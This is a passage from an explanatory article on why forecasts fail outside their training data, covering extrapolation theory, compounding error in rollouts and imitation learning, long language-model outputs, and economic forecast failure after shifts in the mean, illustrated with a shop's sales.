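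x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880

At 3π the sine is back at 0, while the polynomial has reached about 796. If the polynomial were the true rule, the forecasts made with sine and cosine features would have an error of 99.8%. When TimesFM was given values from the polynomial, it still continued them as a wave. Its low error on the sine therefore reflects the pretrained model's tendency to predict waves, which happened to suit one of the two rules.

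### When the right features are not enough

A second experiment used two rules that grow without repeating, x² and 4^(x−1). They are equal at x = 1 and x = 2 and stay close in between, but at x = 10 the first is 100 and the second is 262,144. Aguilar and colleagues trained on noisy values between 1 and 2 and tested from 2 to 10.

Taking logarithms of both x and y turns y = x² into a straight line, log y = 2 log x. An ordinary least-squares line fitted to the transformed data had an error of 3.2% on the test range. On the same transformed data, a neural network had an error of 83.3%, TabPFN 85.4% and TimesFM 28.3%. TabPFN's error was slightly lower without the logarithms, at 80.3%.

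The logarithm shortens the distance a forecast has to cover, but the test inputs still fall outside the training range. Log x ran from 0 to 0.69 in training and from 0.69 to 2.30 in the test. The model still had to continue a line, and of these four only the least-squares fit was sure to do so.

The wrong transformation was far more damaging. Taking the logarithm of y alone assumes exponential growth, and when the data came from x², the least-squares forecast had an error above 9,999%. In this case there was a sign of the problem within the training window, where the error was 3.2% under the wrong assumption and 1.0% under the right one, but the 3.2% gave no indication that the error outside the window would be thousands of times larger.

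Aguilar and colleagues found a similar result with real planets. They used a planet's distance from its star and the star's mass to predict the planet's orbital period. They trained on 1,881 planets that were closer to their stars than half the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and tested on 481 planets farther out. A network with raw inputs had an error of 79.0%, and using logarithms reduced it only to 60.9%. A least-squares fit to the logarithms had an error of 3.8% and recovered Kepler's law almost exactly, with an exponent of 1.493 for distance rather than 1.5.

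### How far extrapolation can be safe

Some assumptions do guarantee good answers outside the data. *Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) studies holomorphic functions, which are smooth functions that equal a convergent power series near every point, even for complex inputs. Sines, exponentials and polynomials are holomorphic, but |x| isn't because it has a corner.

Two holomorphic functions that agree exactly on an interval agree everywhere, so with perfect data, assuming the function is holomorphic would leave only one possible continuation. Real data are finite and noisy, and the sine and the polynomial that approximates it are both holomorphic. In practice, the accuracy of the extrapolation therefore depends on how much a small error grows beyond the range of the data.

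With one variable the answer is fairly simple. Suppose the data cover the range from −1 to 1, and a forecaster fits a polynomial of degree n and uses it as far out as ω. Write

ζ(ω) = ω + √(ω² − 1)

How far extrapolation can reach depends on where the function breaks down. For example, 1/(x+3) breaks down at −3, so extrapolation can work for any ω below 3. With exact data, the remaining error is at most a constant times n(ζ(ω)/ζ(3))ⁿ. At ω = 2, the ratio ζ(ω)/ζ(3) is 3.73/5.83, or 0.64, so this error shrinks quickly once n is large enough.

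Noise grows at the same time, by a factor of up to nζ(ω)ⁿ. For ω = 2 and degree 10, that is about 5 million. The sine function has no singularities, so a polynomial can in principle extrapolate it from [−π, π] to 3π, which corresponds to ω = 3. But at degree 20, noise can then grow by a factor of up to about 4 × 10¹⁶, and even a computer's rounding errors could spoil the result. A forecaster can control the noise by raising the degree very slowly as data accumulate, but the error then falls much more slowly.

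Adcock and colleagues extend the guarantee to functions of many variables. For a test function with 32 variables, it covers a region up to about 1.34 times as wide as the training range in every direction. Close to that limit, the guaranteed error hardly falls as data are added. If the error has to fall roughly in proportion to the number of examples, their formula allows a region only about 1.04 times as wide. The region can extend much further in some variables if the function is smooth enough in them.

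Their experiments went beyond what the theory covered. For the same function, a polynomial fit kept improving with more data even on regions 1.6 and 1.8 times as wide. They also trained ordinary tanh networks on a formula for an electrical circuit with six inputs. Halving the error took about 6 times as much data inside the training range and about 38 times as much on a range 1.3 times as wide.

These results limit Rocha and colleagues' claim that a model generalises outside its data only if its structure matches the process that generated the data. Adcock and colleagues' polynomials and networks are approximations, yet their errors outside the range shrink with more data. The claim is more convincing for extrapolation over unlimited distances, as the straight line extrapolated from x² shows.

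A forecaster can't rely on the theorems directly. The proofs use specially constructed networks, the polynomial method is generally impractical to compute, and both approaches require the user to specify in advance how far the test range extends. The theory also assumes one fixed, smooth rule and leaves out extrapolation in time. It could apply to a shop whose sales drift slightly outside their usual range, but not to one whose long-run average sales change overnight.

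### Does built-in structure solve the problem?

Physical laws are the best argument for building structure into a model. Dakhmouche and Gorji point out that the Navier–Stokes equations describe both smooth and turbulent flow, but a network trained only on smooth flow predicts turbulence badly. They attribute the difference to variety in a model's building blocks. For instance, a sine satisfies a second-order differential equation, and blocks that all obey some simpler equation can't produce a sine.

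To test the idea, they combined sigmoid sub-networks of different depths into one model. Its mean squared error outside the training range fell from 1.172 to 0.082 on a sine and from 0.218 to 0.149 on a quadratic, but rose from 0.0018 to 0.0076 on the tanh function. On electricity data, the error fell from 15.0 to 11.5 over the shortest test window but only from 12.2 to 12.0 over the longest. According to their theorem, the output of each sub-network eventually levels off. The sum of the outputs therefore levels off too, so the advantage on the sine can't last far beyond the data.

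The sine and cosine features can greatly reduce error outside the training data, but much of that benefit is lost if their frequency is slightly wrong. Aguilar and colleagues tested functions of several repeating inputs. Outside the training data, the typical error was 0.554 with no periodic features, 0.008 with the correct frequency, and 0.258 with a frequency 10% too low. Inside the training data, the wrong frequency had the smaller error, 0.004 against 0.008, so a user who compared the two fits there would have picked the wrong one.

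Giving a network the correct features for only some of its inputs can be worse than giving it none. In a test with four interacting inputs, this produced errors between 0.503 and 0.599, compared with 0.353 for no features. A network with the correct features also needs enough training data. In these tests the required number of examples grew roughly as 4 to the power of the number of inputs, which is 256 for four inputs and about 65,000 for eight.

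Training alone does not reliably find the structure. Aguilar and colleagues gave several kinds of sequence model a repeating pattern and varied how they described each position. When they supplied the exact period, the average error on later positions was at most about 0.2%. Models with adjustable frequencies could have expressed the same solution, but training often failed to reach it. Rocha and colleagues likewise observe that the known remedies work because a person built in the right structure.

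To choose between candidate structures, one can hold back a strip of data at the edge of the range, train each candidate on the rest and keep the one that predicts the strip best. This works better than comparing their fit on randomly held-out data. Aguilar and colleagues tested it on the sine in 300 trials with four candidates. It selected the periodic features every time, while ordinary cross-validation selected them in 81.3% of trials and a polynomial in the rest.

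The method works only if one of the candidates is correct and the data already include a strip where the candidates' predictions differ. The shop's records from before the road closure contain no such strip.

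## Why do errors grow when a predictor feeds on its own forecasts?

In a rollout, each forecast becomes an input to the next, so an error at one step affects every later step. The harm depends on how the model responds to small differences in its input. With the shop's formula, an input that is 10 too high gives a forecast that is 8 too high, so old errors shrink. They would grow if the same input gave a forecast that was 11 too high.

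A short calculation limits the total error. Let F be the true rule and f the model's rule, and let z(k) be the true value k steps after the forecast origin and ẑ(k) its forecast. Assume that the model is off by at most ε whenever it starts from a true value. Assume also that two inputs a distance d apart give outputs at most L·d apart, so that L measures the model's sensitivity. The error e(k) is the distance between ẑ(k) and z(k). *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) splits the next error into two parts:

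e(k+1) = |f(ẑ(k)) − F(z(k))| ≤ |f(ẑ(k)) − f(z(k))| + |f(z(k)) − F(z(k))| ≤ L·e(k) + ε

The rollout starts from a real observation, so e(0) is zero. The error is then at most ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two and ε(1 + L + L²) after three. After H steps the sum is

e(H) ≤ ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

or simply Hε when L is exactly 1. If the starting value is itself wrong by e(0), the version in *SJEPA* (2026) adds L^H·e(0). With ε at 0.01, the limits are:

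| Sensitivity L | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

Actual errors are often smaller than the formula's limit, because errors of opposite sign partly cancel. The shop's errors don't cancel after the road closure, because its model always forecasts 6 more than the new rule gives from the same day's sales. With L at 0.8, a rollout is on average 6 too high one day ahead, 10.8 two days ahead and eventually 30, exactly matching the formula's limit.

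The calculation requires the model to be accurate only at true values, but it also assumes that the limit on the model's sensitivity holds at the forecast values. This is hard to check because those values may lie outside the training data. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses the sensitivity of the true rule instead, but the model must then be accurate at the forecast values, where it may have had no data.

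### How long one odd reading lasts

Suppose the shop forecasts sales by averaging the last five days. It sells 100 every day except one, when a coach party lifts sales to 160. The table compares one-step forecasts, made each evening with the latest real sales, with a single rollout made on the evening of the coach party.

| Days after the coach party | One-step forecasts | Rollout |
|---|---|---|
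| 1 | 112 | 112 |
| 2 | 112 | 114.4 |
| 3 | 112 | 117.3 |
| 4 | 112 | 120.7 |
| 5 | 112 | 124.9 |
| 6 | 100 | 117.9 |
| Far ahead | 100 | 120 |

When real sales keep coming in, the odd reading of 160 leaves the five-day window after five forecasts and stops affecting the average. In the rollout it leaves the window too, but the five forecasts it raised are now the window's contents. They keep the average up, and the rollout settles permanently at 120.

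In a model that pulls towards a fixed mean, the effect of an odd reading also outlasts the window, but it fades. The shop's autoregression has a window of one day, and its successive forecasts after a reading of 160 are 148, 138.4, 130.7 and so on, back towards 100.

### Chaos, model error and unfamiliar inputs

Cai and Lin (2026), in *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud*, derive a formula that separates three causes of growing error. For a single variable and small errors it is

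e(t) ≈ (a + b)·e(t−1) + ε(t)

Here a is the slope of the true rule, ε(t) is the new error the model would make even from a perfect input, and b is the rate at which that error changes with the input.

The slope a is a property of the real system, and in a chaotic system it multiplies small differences even if the model is perfect. One example is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1, keeps only the part after the decimal point, and repeats. An error of one in a million in the starting value grows to more than half the whole range in 19 steps. Measuring the start a thousand times more precisely delays this by only about ten steps. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz made this effect famous as a reason why detailed weather forecasts have a limited range, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites his 1972 work as an early observation of compounding error.

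Model error, ε(t), needs no chaos. The shop's true rule shrinks differences, yet its outdated mean adds a new error every day.

The term b matters when forecasts carry the input away from the training data. For example, the small network that imitated x² was close inside its training range but far too low at x = 6. A rollout that leaves its training range therefore makes larger new errors, which can push it further out.

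Cai and Lin looked for this feedback in a neural weather model. The mean absolute error for air temperature near the ground rose from 0.599 after 6 hours to 2.609 after 168 hours. Over the same period, a measure of the statistical distance between forecast and real weather maps rose from 0.007 to 1.105. After a single one-hour step, the forecast maps looked right to the eye, but a simple classifier using the model's internal representation of them distinguished them from real data with nearly 100% accuracy.

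However, a classifier can detect harmless differences, and both measures would rise together if chaos were the only cause. Their comparison with direct prediction is better evidence. They had the model predict the chosen horizon in one step, and its error grew much more slowly than the rollout's. Both forecasts were of the same weather, so atmospheric chaos alone cannot explain the gap. Averaging may still explain some of it, because a model trained for a distant horizon can lower its error by predicting something close to the mean of the possible outcomes, while a rollout tends to follow one possible course.

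One remedy, Self-Output Fine-Tuning, trains the model further on its own one-step forecasts so that such inputs become familiar. It reportedly reduced both the errors and the distance from real weather substantially. An improvement this large suggests that unfamiliar inputs contributed to the errors.

### Training on the true history

Sequence models are usually trained by teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each value from the true values before it, even if it would have predicted those values wrongly. This keeps one bad prediction from spoiling the rest of a training example. In use, the true values aren't available, so the model gets its own outputs instead, and errors in those outputs are likely to give it inputs unlike the ones it was trained on.

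Esmail, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Autoregressive Sequence Models Forecast Physical Wavefields?*, studied how these errors grow in forecasts of simulated earthquake recordings. The model had to continue a wave for hundreds of steps. Each predicted piece was slightly mistimed, and these timing errors added up until the forecast was out of step with the recorded wave, although its overall shape could still look correct. In the worst cases, part of the predicted wave was upside down.

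Training the model to predict four pieces at a time instead of one accounted for almost all of the improvement over the single-piece model, a gain of 0.042 in the median correlation with the true wave on 10,000 test events. Rollouts failed when the model started with much less real signal than the stretch between the arrival of the earthquake's first waves and its slower second waves.

The best-known theory of this mismatch comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act from records of an expert, for example by copying a driver's steering. The program's own actions determine the situations it meets next, so driving with the learned rule is a kind of rollout. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved that a program that errs on a share ε of the expert's situations can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps of its own, a limit that grows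 with the square of the number of steps.

With ε at 0.01 and T at 100, that limit is 100 mistakes, or one at every step. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected number would be 1. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square informally. A first mistake can put the program in situations that the expert never met, and it may then get every remaining step wrong. If it always did, the expected number of mistakes would be about 37 out of 100.

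The square is not just a product of loose mathematics. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote an exact formula for one case of sequence prediction:

expected mistakes = T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

It gives about 29 for the same numbers. The formula fits a sequence of 0s and 1s in which one error flips every later output until another error happens to flip them back.

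In their own method, DAgger, the program acts, an expert says what it should have done in each situation it reached, and the program is trained again with those answers added to its data. The limit on the total error then becomes u·T·ε, where u is the most that a single mistake can add to the total if the expert takes over afterwards. If an expert could recover within a few steps, u is small and the total grows only in proportion to T.

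### When imitation errors stay small, and when they explode

Later work found that the errors of plain imitation can grow more slowly than the square of the run's length. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse whole runs instead of single steps. As a simplified case, suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and a learner picks, from a million candidate rules, one that matches the expert throughout 1,000 recorded runs. A candidate that departs from the expert at some point in at least 2% of runs would pass with a probability of at most 0.98^1000, or about 2 in a billion. The chance that any of the million candidates is such a rule and passes is therefore below 0.2%. The chosen rule almost certainly stays with the expert in at least 98% of runs, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

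This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, who took the error rate per step as given. In the simplified case, that rate falls as runs get longer, because the learner has more chances to discard bad rules. The argument holds only if the same rule applies at every step and the expert's rule is among the candidates. Foster and colleagues show that if the expert acts partly at random, quadratic growth is unavoidable in general, although growth is linear when mistakes are recoverable.

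They tested the theory on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. They trained the imitators with the logarithmic loss, which penalises an imitator for giving the expert's action a low probability. The imitators did no worse on longer runs when the score was scaled to remove the effect of length. Length also made little difference overall in simplified tests with text, though those results were less clear.

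A learned word or chess move can match the expert's exactly, but a learned steering angle will nearly always be slightly different. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can then grow much faster than quadratically. Even in stable systems, where the effect of a small push dies out by itself, there are tasks on which any learner that produces a smooth rule without randomness makes larger errors than it does on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

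The proof uses two possible systems, each with an expert that keeps it steady but would destabilise the other. The recorded data are not enough to tell which system is real. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the expert. In a simulation of such a system, steering at random or not at all produced larger errors at first, but those errors did not build up, and both approaches ended up doing better than all the learned rules.

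The result has exceptions. Learners do better when the expert's data include a wide range of situations, and the proof does not cover some more complicated rules. In the same simulation, executing four or eight predicted actions at a time reduced the error. If the system itself is unstable, no learner trained only on recordings can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

### Forecasting each horizon directly

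A forecaster can avoid the feedback by training the model to predict day 10 directly from today's data, without forecasting the days between. No forecast then serves as an input, so L drops out of the bound. But Li and colleagues note that direct prediction moves the difficulty without removing it. The task is harder because a single formula has to capture ten days of change.

One-step training gives errors at every step the same weight, even though early errors have more time to grow. If the true rule multiplies errors by 1.1 at each step, an error in the first of 50 steps is about 107 times larger by the end, while an error in the last step doesn't grow at all. Training on the final outcome weights each step by its effect on that outcome. This also works for rollouts, but it takes more computation.

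Li and colleagues used simulated bodies to compare their direct model with MoSim, a physics model that predicts one step at a time and feeds each forecast into the next. When a trained controller moved a simulated cheetah, with short stretches of random movement mixed in, the squared error one step ahead was 0.19 for the direct model and 0.28 for MoSim. At 100 steps, the errors were 0.45 and 11.0. But when the movements were purely random, MoSim had the smaller error at 200 steps, 0.32 against 0.51, so the length of the horizon does not by itself determine which method is better.

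Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, work out the trade-off for stable linear systems with plenty of data. If the model has the right form and the data record the system's full state, one-step training followed by a rollout has the lowest error. The shop's autoregression is a simple example. With a known mean, N past days and a noise variance of σ², their formulas give these additions to the expected squared error two days ahead, on top of the unavoidable noise:

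- rollout: 4φ²σ²/N
- direct forecast: (1 + 3φ²)σ²/N

With φ at 0.8, the factors are 2.56 for the rollout and 2.92 for the direct forecast, so the choice between them hardly matters. With φ at 0.2, they are 0.16 and 1.12, so the direct forecast adds seven times as much error. The rollout estimates only φ and then squares it, so when φ is small, an error in the estimate has little effect on the forecast.

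Incomplete data can reverse the ranking, making direct forecasts more accurate than rollouts. Suppose the shop's till miscounts sales by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2.5. The miscounts weaken the relation between one day's record and the next, so a one-step model fitted to the records has a coefficient of 0.64 instead of 0.8. A rollout multiplies by 0.64 at every step, so after a recorded day 10 above average, it forecasts sales 1.1 above average five days later. A direct forecast gives 2.6, the best possible from that day's figure alone. Somalwar and colleagues find the same advantage for direct forecasts when a model wrongly treats the latest observation as the whole state of the system. A one-step model that used several past days could also recover part of the lost accuracy.

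Tests on real data give mixed results. In *Reviving Error Correction in Modern Deep Time-Series Forecasting*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) compared rollouts with direct forecasts on electricity, weather and transformer data, using two neural networks. Rollouts matched or beat direct forecasts in 7 of 12 cases. The rollouts predicted values in blocks. In one test, the model used 96 past values to predict the next 96, so from the second block on, its input consisted entirely of its own forecasts. Its error was up to 28.8% higher than with true inputs.

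Nguyen and colleagues still let the forecaster feed on its own forecasts, but added a second, smaller network that predicts its errors. This corrector takes the input and the forecast, splits the forecast into a slow trend and a seasonal remainder, and computes a correction for each. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how much of the correction to apply. For one dataset, training the corrector took about a minute, compared with ten minutes for the forecaster. They report consistent improvements across four forecasters and ten datasets.

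The corrector learned from a tenth of the data, which the forecaster had not used to fit its weights, so some of the improvement could come from the extra, more recent data and not from the correction method. The corrector can also learn only the errors that occurred in that stretch. A corrector trained on the shop's records before day 61 would not have learned to subtract 30.

Forecasters can also shorten the chain of predictions without eliminating it. *Macro-from-Micro Planning for High-Quality and Parallelized Autoregressive Long Video Generation* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that predicts a few key frames of each video segment together and fills in the rest afterwards, so errors pass from segment to segment instead of from frame to frame.

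### Does a long text have to go wrong?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has used compounding error to argue that language models are a dead end. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

(1 − e)^n

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of an error-free answer is 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000. LeCun thinks only a major redesign could fix this.

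The arithmetic is right if e is the same for every token and no error can be undone, but neither assumption is safe. Most tokens in a text are easy to predict. If only ten of a thousand tokens carry a 1% risk and the rest are practically certain, the answer is correct about 90% of the time. (The risk can also be large from the first token, for example in an altered version of a familiar puzzle.)

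The ability to repair errors changes the result even more. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of introducing an error, and once the text has gone wrong, each further step has a 20% chance of correcting it. The chance that the text is on track then settles at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.01), or about 95%, however long it gets. Models that write out their reasoning before answering can make such repairs by going back and changing an earlier step.

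*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how accuracy falls as tasks get longer. It tested five models from that year, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on tasks that each repeat one simple operation: moving every letter of a string one place along the alphabet, adding long numbers, or multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. The models had no calculators or other tools, and an answer counted as correct only if every position was right.

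Independent errors at a constant rate would give LeCun's curve, and the data ruled it out in all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed high for short strings and then collapsed, at lengths between 7 and 344 depending on the model and the task. Hou and colleagues describe this with an error rate that rises with length:

accuracy = exp(−β·N·α^(N−1))

where N is the length, β the basic error rate and α, which came out between 1.003 and 1.10, the growth per extra position. With β at 0.0001 and α at 1.05, for example, accuracy is 95% at length 50, 29% at 100 and 2% at 120. A constant error rate that also gave 95% at length 50 would still give 88% at 120. Other curves with a similar drop fitted the data about as well, so the exact formula remains open.

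LeCun's formula assumes a constant error rate, but accuracy on long strings was even lower than it predicts, which favours his conclusion. Accuracy dropped just as sharply in reasoning models such as GPT-5, so whatever checking they did was not enough on these tasks. But the results don't show that early errors cause later ones. In the letter task, each position has its own answer, and a wrong letter doesn't make the next one harder to work out. A model might lose track of its position more often in longer strings. Hou and colleagues say the mechanism is unknown.

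We also can't conclude much from these tasks about work that can be checked along the way. A model can add two numbers again or test a program, and then correct what it wrote. On day 60, the shop can't check its rollout for day 70 this way, because it would have to compare the forecast with sales that have not happened yet.

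## What happens to forecasts when the world changes without notice?

Forecast failure is economists' term for errors much larger than a model's past record led users to expect. The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry found that a wrong model rarely causes forecast failure while the world is stable. A location shift, which is a change in the long-run mean, causes it even if the model was exactly right beforehand.

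### Why a wrong model can still forecast well

Suppose the shop drops its formula and forecasts sales of 100 every evening. This model is wrong because it ignores the link between one day's sales and the next. Its errors have a standard deviation of 5 instead of 3, but they average zero, and the shop can measure their size from its old records. A 95% interval of 100 ± 9.8 therefore still contains 95% of outcomes.

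Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, show that the same is true of a model that omits important variables. In a stable world, the model's constant term absorbs each missing variable's average effect. The variable's movements around its average make the forecasts less precise, but not systematically too high or too low. If the model has no constant term, its forecasts can be biased. Intervals can also be too narrow if each error tends to resemble the one before, and ordinary forecasts may then look like failures.

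To see which mistakes do serious damage, Clements and Hendry split the forecast error into parts, one for each source. They call this a forecast-error taxonomy. For the shop, write m₁ and φ₁ for the mean and coefficient in the model, and m₂ and φ₂ for the true values after a break. One step ahead,

actual − forecast = (1 − φ₂)(m₂ − m₁) + (φ₂ − φ₁)(y(t) − m₁) + noise

The first term comes from the move in the mean, and it is the same every day. The second comes from the change in the coefficient. Its sign depends on whether today's sales are above or below the old mean, so it averages zero as long as the mean hasn't moved. Here is what several kinds of mistake do to the shop's one-step forecasts:

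| What is wrong | Average error | Typical size (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 3.0 |
| Mean and coefficient estimated from 60 days | about 0 | 3.05 |
| Till miscounts today's sales (standard deviation 2.5) | 0 | 3.6 |
| Coefficient falls from 0.8 to 0.2, mean stays at 100 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Model forecasts 100 every day | 0 | 5.0 |
| Mean falls from 100 to 70 | −6 | 6.7 |

Only the last mistake makes the forecasts miss in the same direction day after day. Hendry (2000) also concludes in *A General Forecast-error Taxonomy*, without assuming a particular model, that such shifts are a major cause of systematic failure and that other sources seem to pose fewer problems.

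A change in the coefficient can still cause large errors. If the shop's coefficient went from 0.8 to −0.8, so that good days preceded bad ones, the typical error would be 8.5, worse than after the road closure. But the errors would still average zero, and they would matter less at longer horizons because sales and forecasts would both return to 100. After a location shift, errors grow with the horizon.

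### Steering back to the old mean

On any evening from day 60 on, the shop's old model forecasts 100 + 0.8^h(y − 100) for h days ahead, where y is today's sales. The average outcome under the new rule is 70 + 0.8^h(y − 70). Subtracting one from the other leaves

average amount too high = 30(1 − 0.8^h)

Today's sales cancel out, so this excess is the same on the first evening as it is a year later.

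| Horizon | Forecast too high by | Outcomes inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 6.0 | 48% |
| 5 days | 20.2 | 1% |
| 20 days | 29.7 | almost none |

The one-step forecasts can appear to follow the fall. Suppose sales are 100 on day 60, ignoring noise. The model forecasts 100 for day 61, and the shop sells 94. It forecasts 95.2 for day 62, and the shop sells 89.2. As sales fall, each later forecast is lower than the last but higher than the previous day's sales, because the model predicts a recovery. Once sales have settled at 70, it forecasts 76 every evening.

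A model with no fixed mean avoids this problem. If the shop forecast that tomorrow's sales would be the same as today's, its forecasts would be right on average once sales had settled. In ordinary times, this crude method has a typical error of 3.2, only slightly worse than the correct formula's 3.0.

Clements and Hendry (2008), in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, list textbook results that no longer hold once the distribution of the data can change. A well-specified model need not forecast better than a badly specified one. Variables that really cause the outcome need not predict it better than irrelevant ones. Even the conditional mean, the average outcome given everything known so far, need not have the smallest expected squared error, because it averages over a distribution that no longer applies.

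### When a new coefficient moves the mean

So far we have changed the shop's coefficient while holding its mean at 100. If we write the rule as y(t) = 20 + 0.8y(t−1) + noise and lower 0.8 to 0.4 without changing the 20, the long-run mean drops from 100 to about 33. The harm to forecasts therefore depends on whether the mean moves, not on which number in the formula has changed.

In *Forecasting from Structural Econometric Models*, Hendry and Mizon (2012) demonstrate this with artificial data. Each value in their series depends on the previous value (with a coefficient of 0.8), a second variable z, and noise. They halve the coefficient after 40 observations and restore it five observations later. They repeat the experiment with different constants and different means for z.

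| Constant | Mean of z | Long-run mean during the break | Effect on forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | stays at 0 | slight |
| 10 | 0 | falls from 50 to 17 | badly biased |
| 0 | 10 | falls from 50 to 17 | badly biased |
| rises from 10 to 50 | 10 | stays at 100 | no failure |

In the second and third cases, the model was correct before the break and the forecaster knew the future values of z, but the forecasts still failed. They recovered as soon as the coefficient returned to 0.8. In the last case, the model left out z, and both the constant and the coefficient changed. Together, these changes left the long-run mean the same, and the forecasts did not fail.

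Each graph in the paper shows a single random draw, so the simulation only illustrates the argument, which depends on the algebra. *An open-model forecast-error taxonomy* supports the third case, in which a change in dynamics can make a correct model with no constant fail if z has a non-zero mean, even when future values of z are known.

Hendry and Mizon call models whose forecasts return to a fixed mean equilibrium-correction models. This very large class includes all regressions, many of the models central banks use, and vector autoregressions, which forecast several series from each other's past values.

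### How three methods use their history

How much a break affects a model also depends on how much of the past the model uses. Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SynForecast* with artificial series. They generated 300 monthly series of 144 observations, then made copies that differed only by one lasting change of level, three times the typical standard deviation. They repeated this five times and moved the break to different positions.

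Three methods forecast the last 18 months of both versions. Seasonal naive repeats the value from the same month a year earlier. AutoETS chooses a form of exponential smoothing and fits it to the whole history. NHITS, a neural network, received only the latest 18 values. Each method's score is its average absolute error divided by that of seasonal naive on the unbroken training data. Without a break, the three scored 1.01, 0.81 and 0.72. The table shows how much the break added to each score.

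| Position of the break | Seasonal naive | AutoETS | NHITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 months before the forecast origin | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 36 months before | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 18 months before | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 6 months before | 1.14 | 0.15 | 1.39 |
| 1 month before | 1.62 | 1.44 | 1.90 |
| 6 months after | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.33 |

Seasonal naive uses only the last year of data. If the break came six months before the forecast origin, 12 of its 18 forecasts copy a month from before the change. If it came one month before, 17 do, about 1.4 times as many, and the added error rises by the same factor. AutoETS uses the whole record, so even a distant break slightly increases its error, but it had mostly adjusted after six months. NHITS was unaffected by breaks well outside its window and did badly with breaks inside it. Its result at 18 months, at the edge of the window, varied so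 much between the five repeats that we can conclude little from it.

NHITS was the most accurate method when the data had no break, but when a break had occurred six months before the forecast, its error was more than twice that of AutoETS. Ranking the methods on data without a break would therefore have favored the wrong one for this case. When the break fell inside the forecast period, the accuracy of all three methods dropped by about the same amount, because the data available to them contained no sign of it.

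Sprangers and colleagues work for the company that makes the software, and they tested one size of shift on one family of artificial series. However, their design isolates the cause well, because the two series in each pair are identical up to the break.

### The recession of 2008

In February 2007, the Bank of England forecast steady growth until the end of 2009. A year later it expected a distinct slowdown. Output then fell at an annual rate of 9%, as Hendry and Mizon recount.

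Castle, Clements and Hendry fitted a range of models to British data from 1958 to the end of 2007 and forecast output growth one step ahead over the next 14 quarters. The autoregressions and vector autoregressions, which had fitted the past best, made large errors when the recession came. The vector autoregression was among the worst, but it became one of the best when they rewrote it in differences with the same estimated coefficients, so that its forecasts no longer reverted to the old mean. This suggests that the coefficients were still useful and that the outdated mean caused most of the error.

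British unemployment in the same recession is a useful comparison. In the early 1990s, a 2% fall in output had raised unemployment from 7% to 10%, but after 2008 a 6% fall raised it only from 5.5% to 8%. A model that predicted unemployment from growth alone would have forecast a much larger rise. Castle and colleagues instead used a relationship that had held for about 150 years, in which unemployment rises when the real interest rate exceeds the real growth rate. Their models, estimated on data up to 2008, forecast 2009 to 2014 without failure.

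Castle and colleagues explain this by saying that two breaks cancelled. Growth collapsed, but the Bank of England cut its rate to 0.5% and bought bonds to bring down longer-term rates, so the gap between interest rates and growth moved much less than either did. Economists call this co-breaking. Castle and colleagues also mention part-time work, flexible pay and people leaving the labour force, which their models did not include. In 1944–49 and 1975–80, when the mean of unemployment did shift, cruder methods forecast better than these models.

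The comparison fits the theory well, but it covers only six yearly forecasts of unemployment, and the researchers judged whether a location shift had occurred after seeing the outcomes. The reasoning may be circular if the failed forecasts are the evidence for a shift. The simulations don't have this problem because their designers set the mean. Kapetanios, Price and Stone (2015), in *Forecasting GDP in the presence of breaks*, add that a break often looks like a change in average growth even when something else changed.

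They also estimated how much past data was still worth using. Shortly after the crash, it was best to ignore almost all data more than three years old. By 2015, longer histories had become useful again. Errors in productivity forecasts lasted longer. The Economics Observatory, a website where economists answer policy questions, describes systematic errors in five-year forecasts by Britain's official budget forecaster. It attributes such errors mainly to models that keep forecasting an old mean or trend after it has shifted.

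### What it would take to forecast the break itself

A forecaster could avoid these failures by predicting the break. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011) set out what that requires in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*. The break must be predictable, and relevant information must exist and reach the forecaster in time. The model must include that information, the forecaster must have a workable way to choose the model, and the resulting forecast must be accurate enough to use.

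The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 illustrates this. Earthquakes have physical causes, so the break was predictable in principle, but no relevant information was available at the time. Once the earthquake had happened, ocean instruments like those in the Pacific could have warned of the wave, but the Indian Ocean had none.

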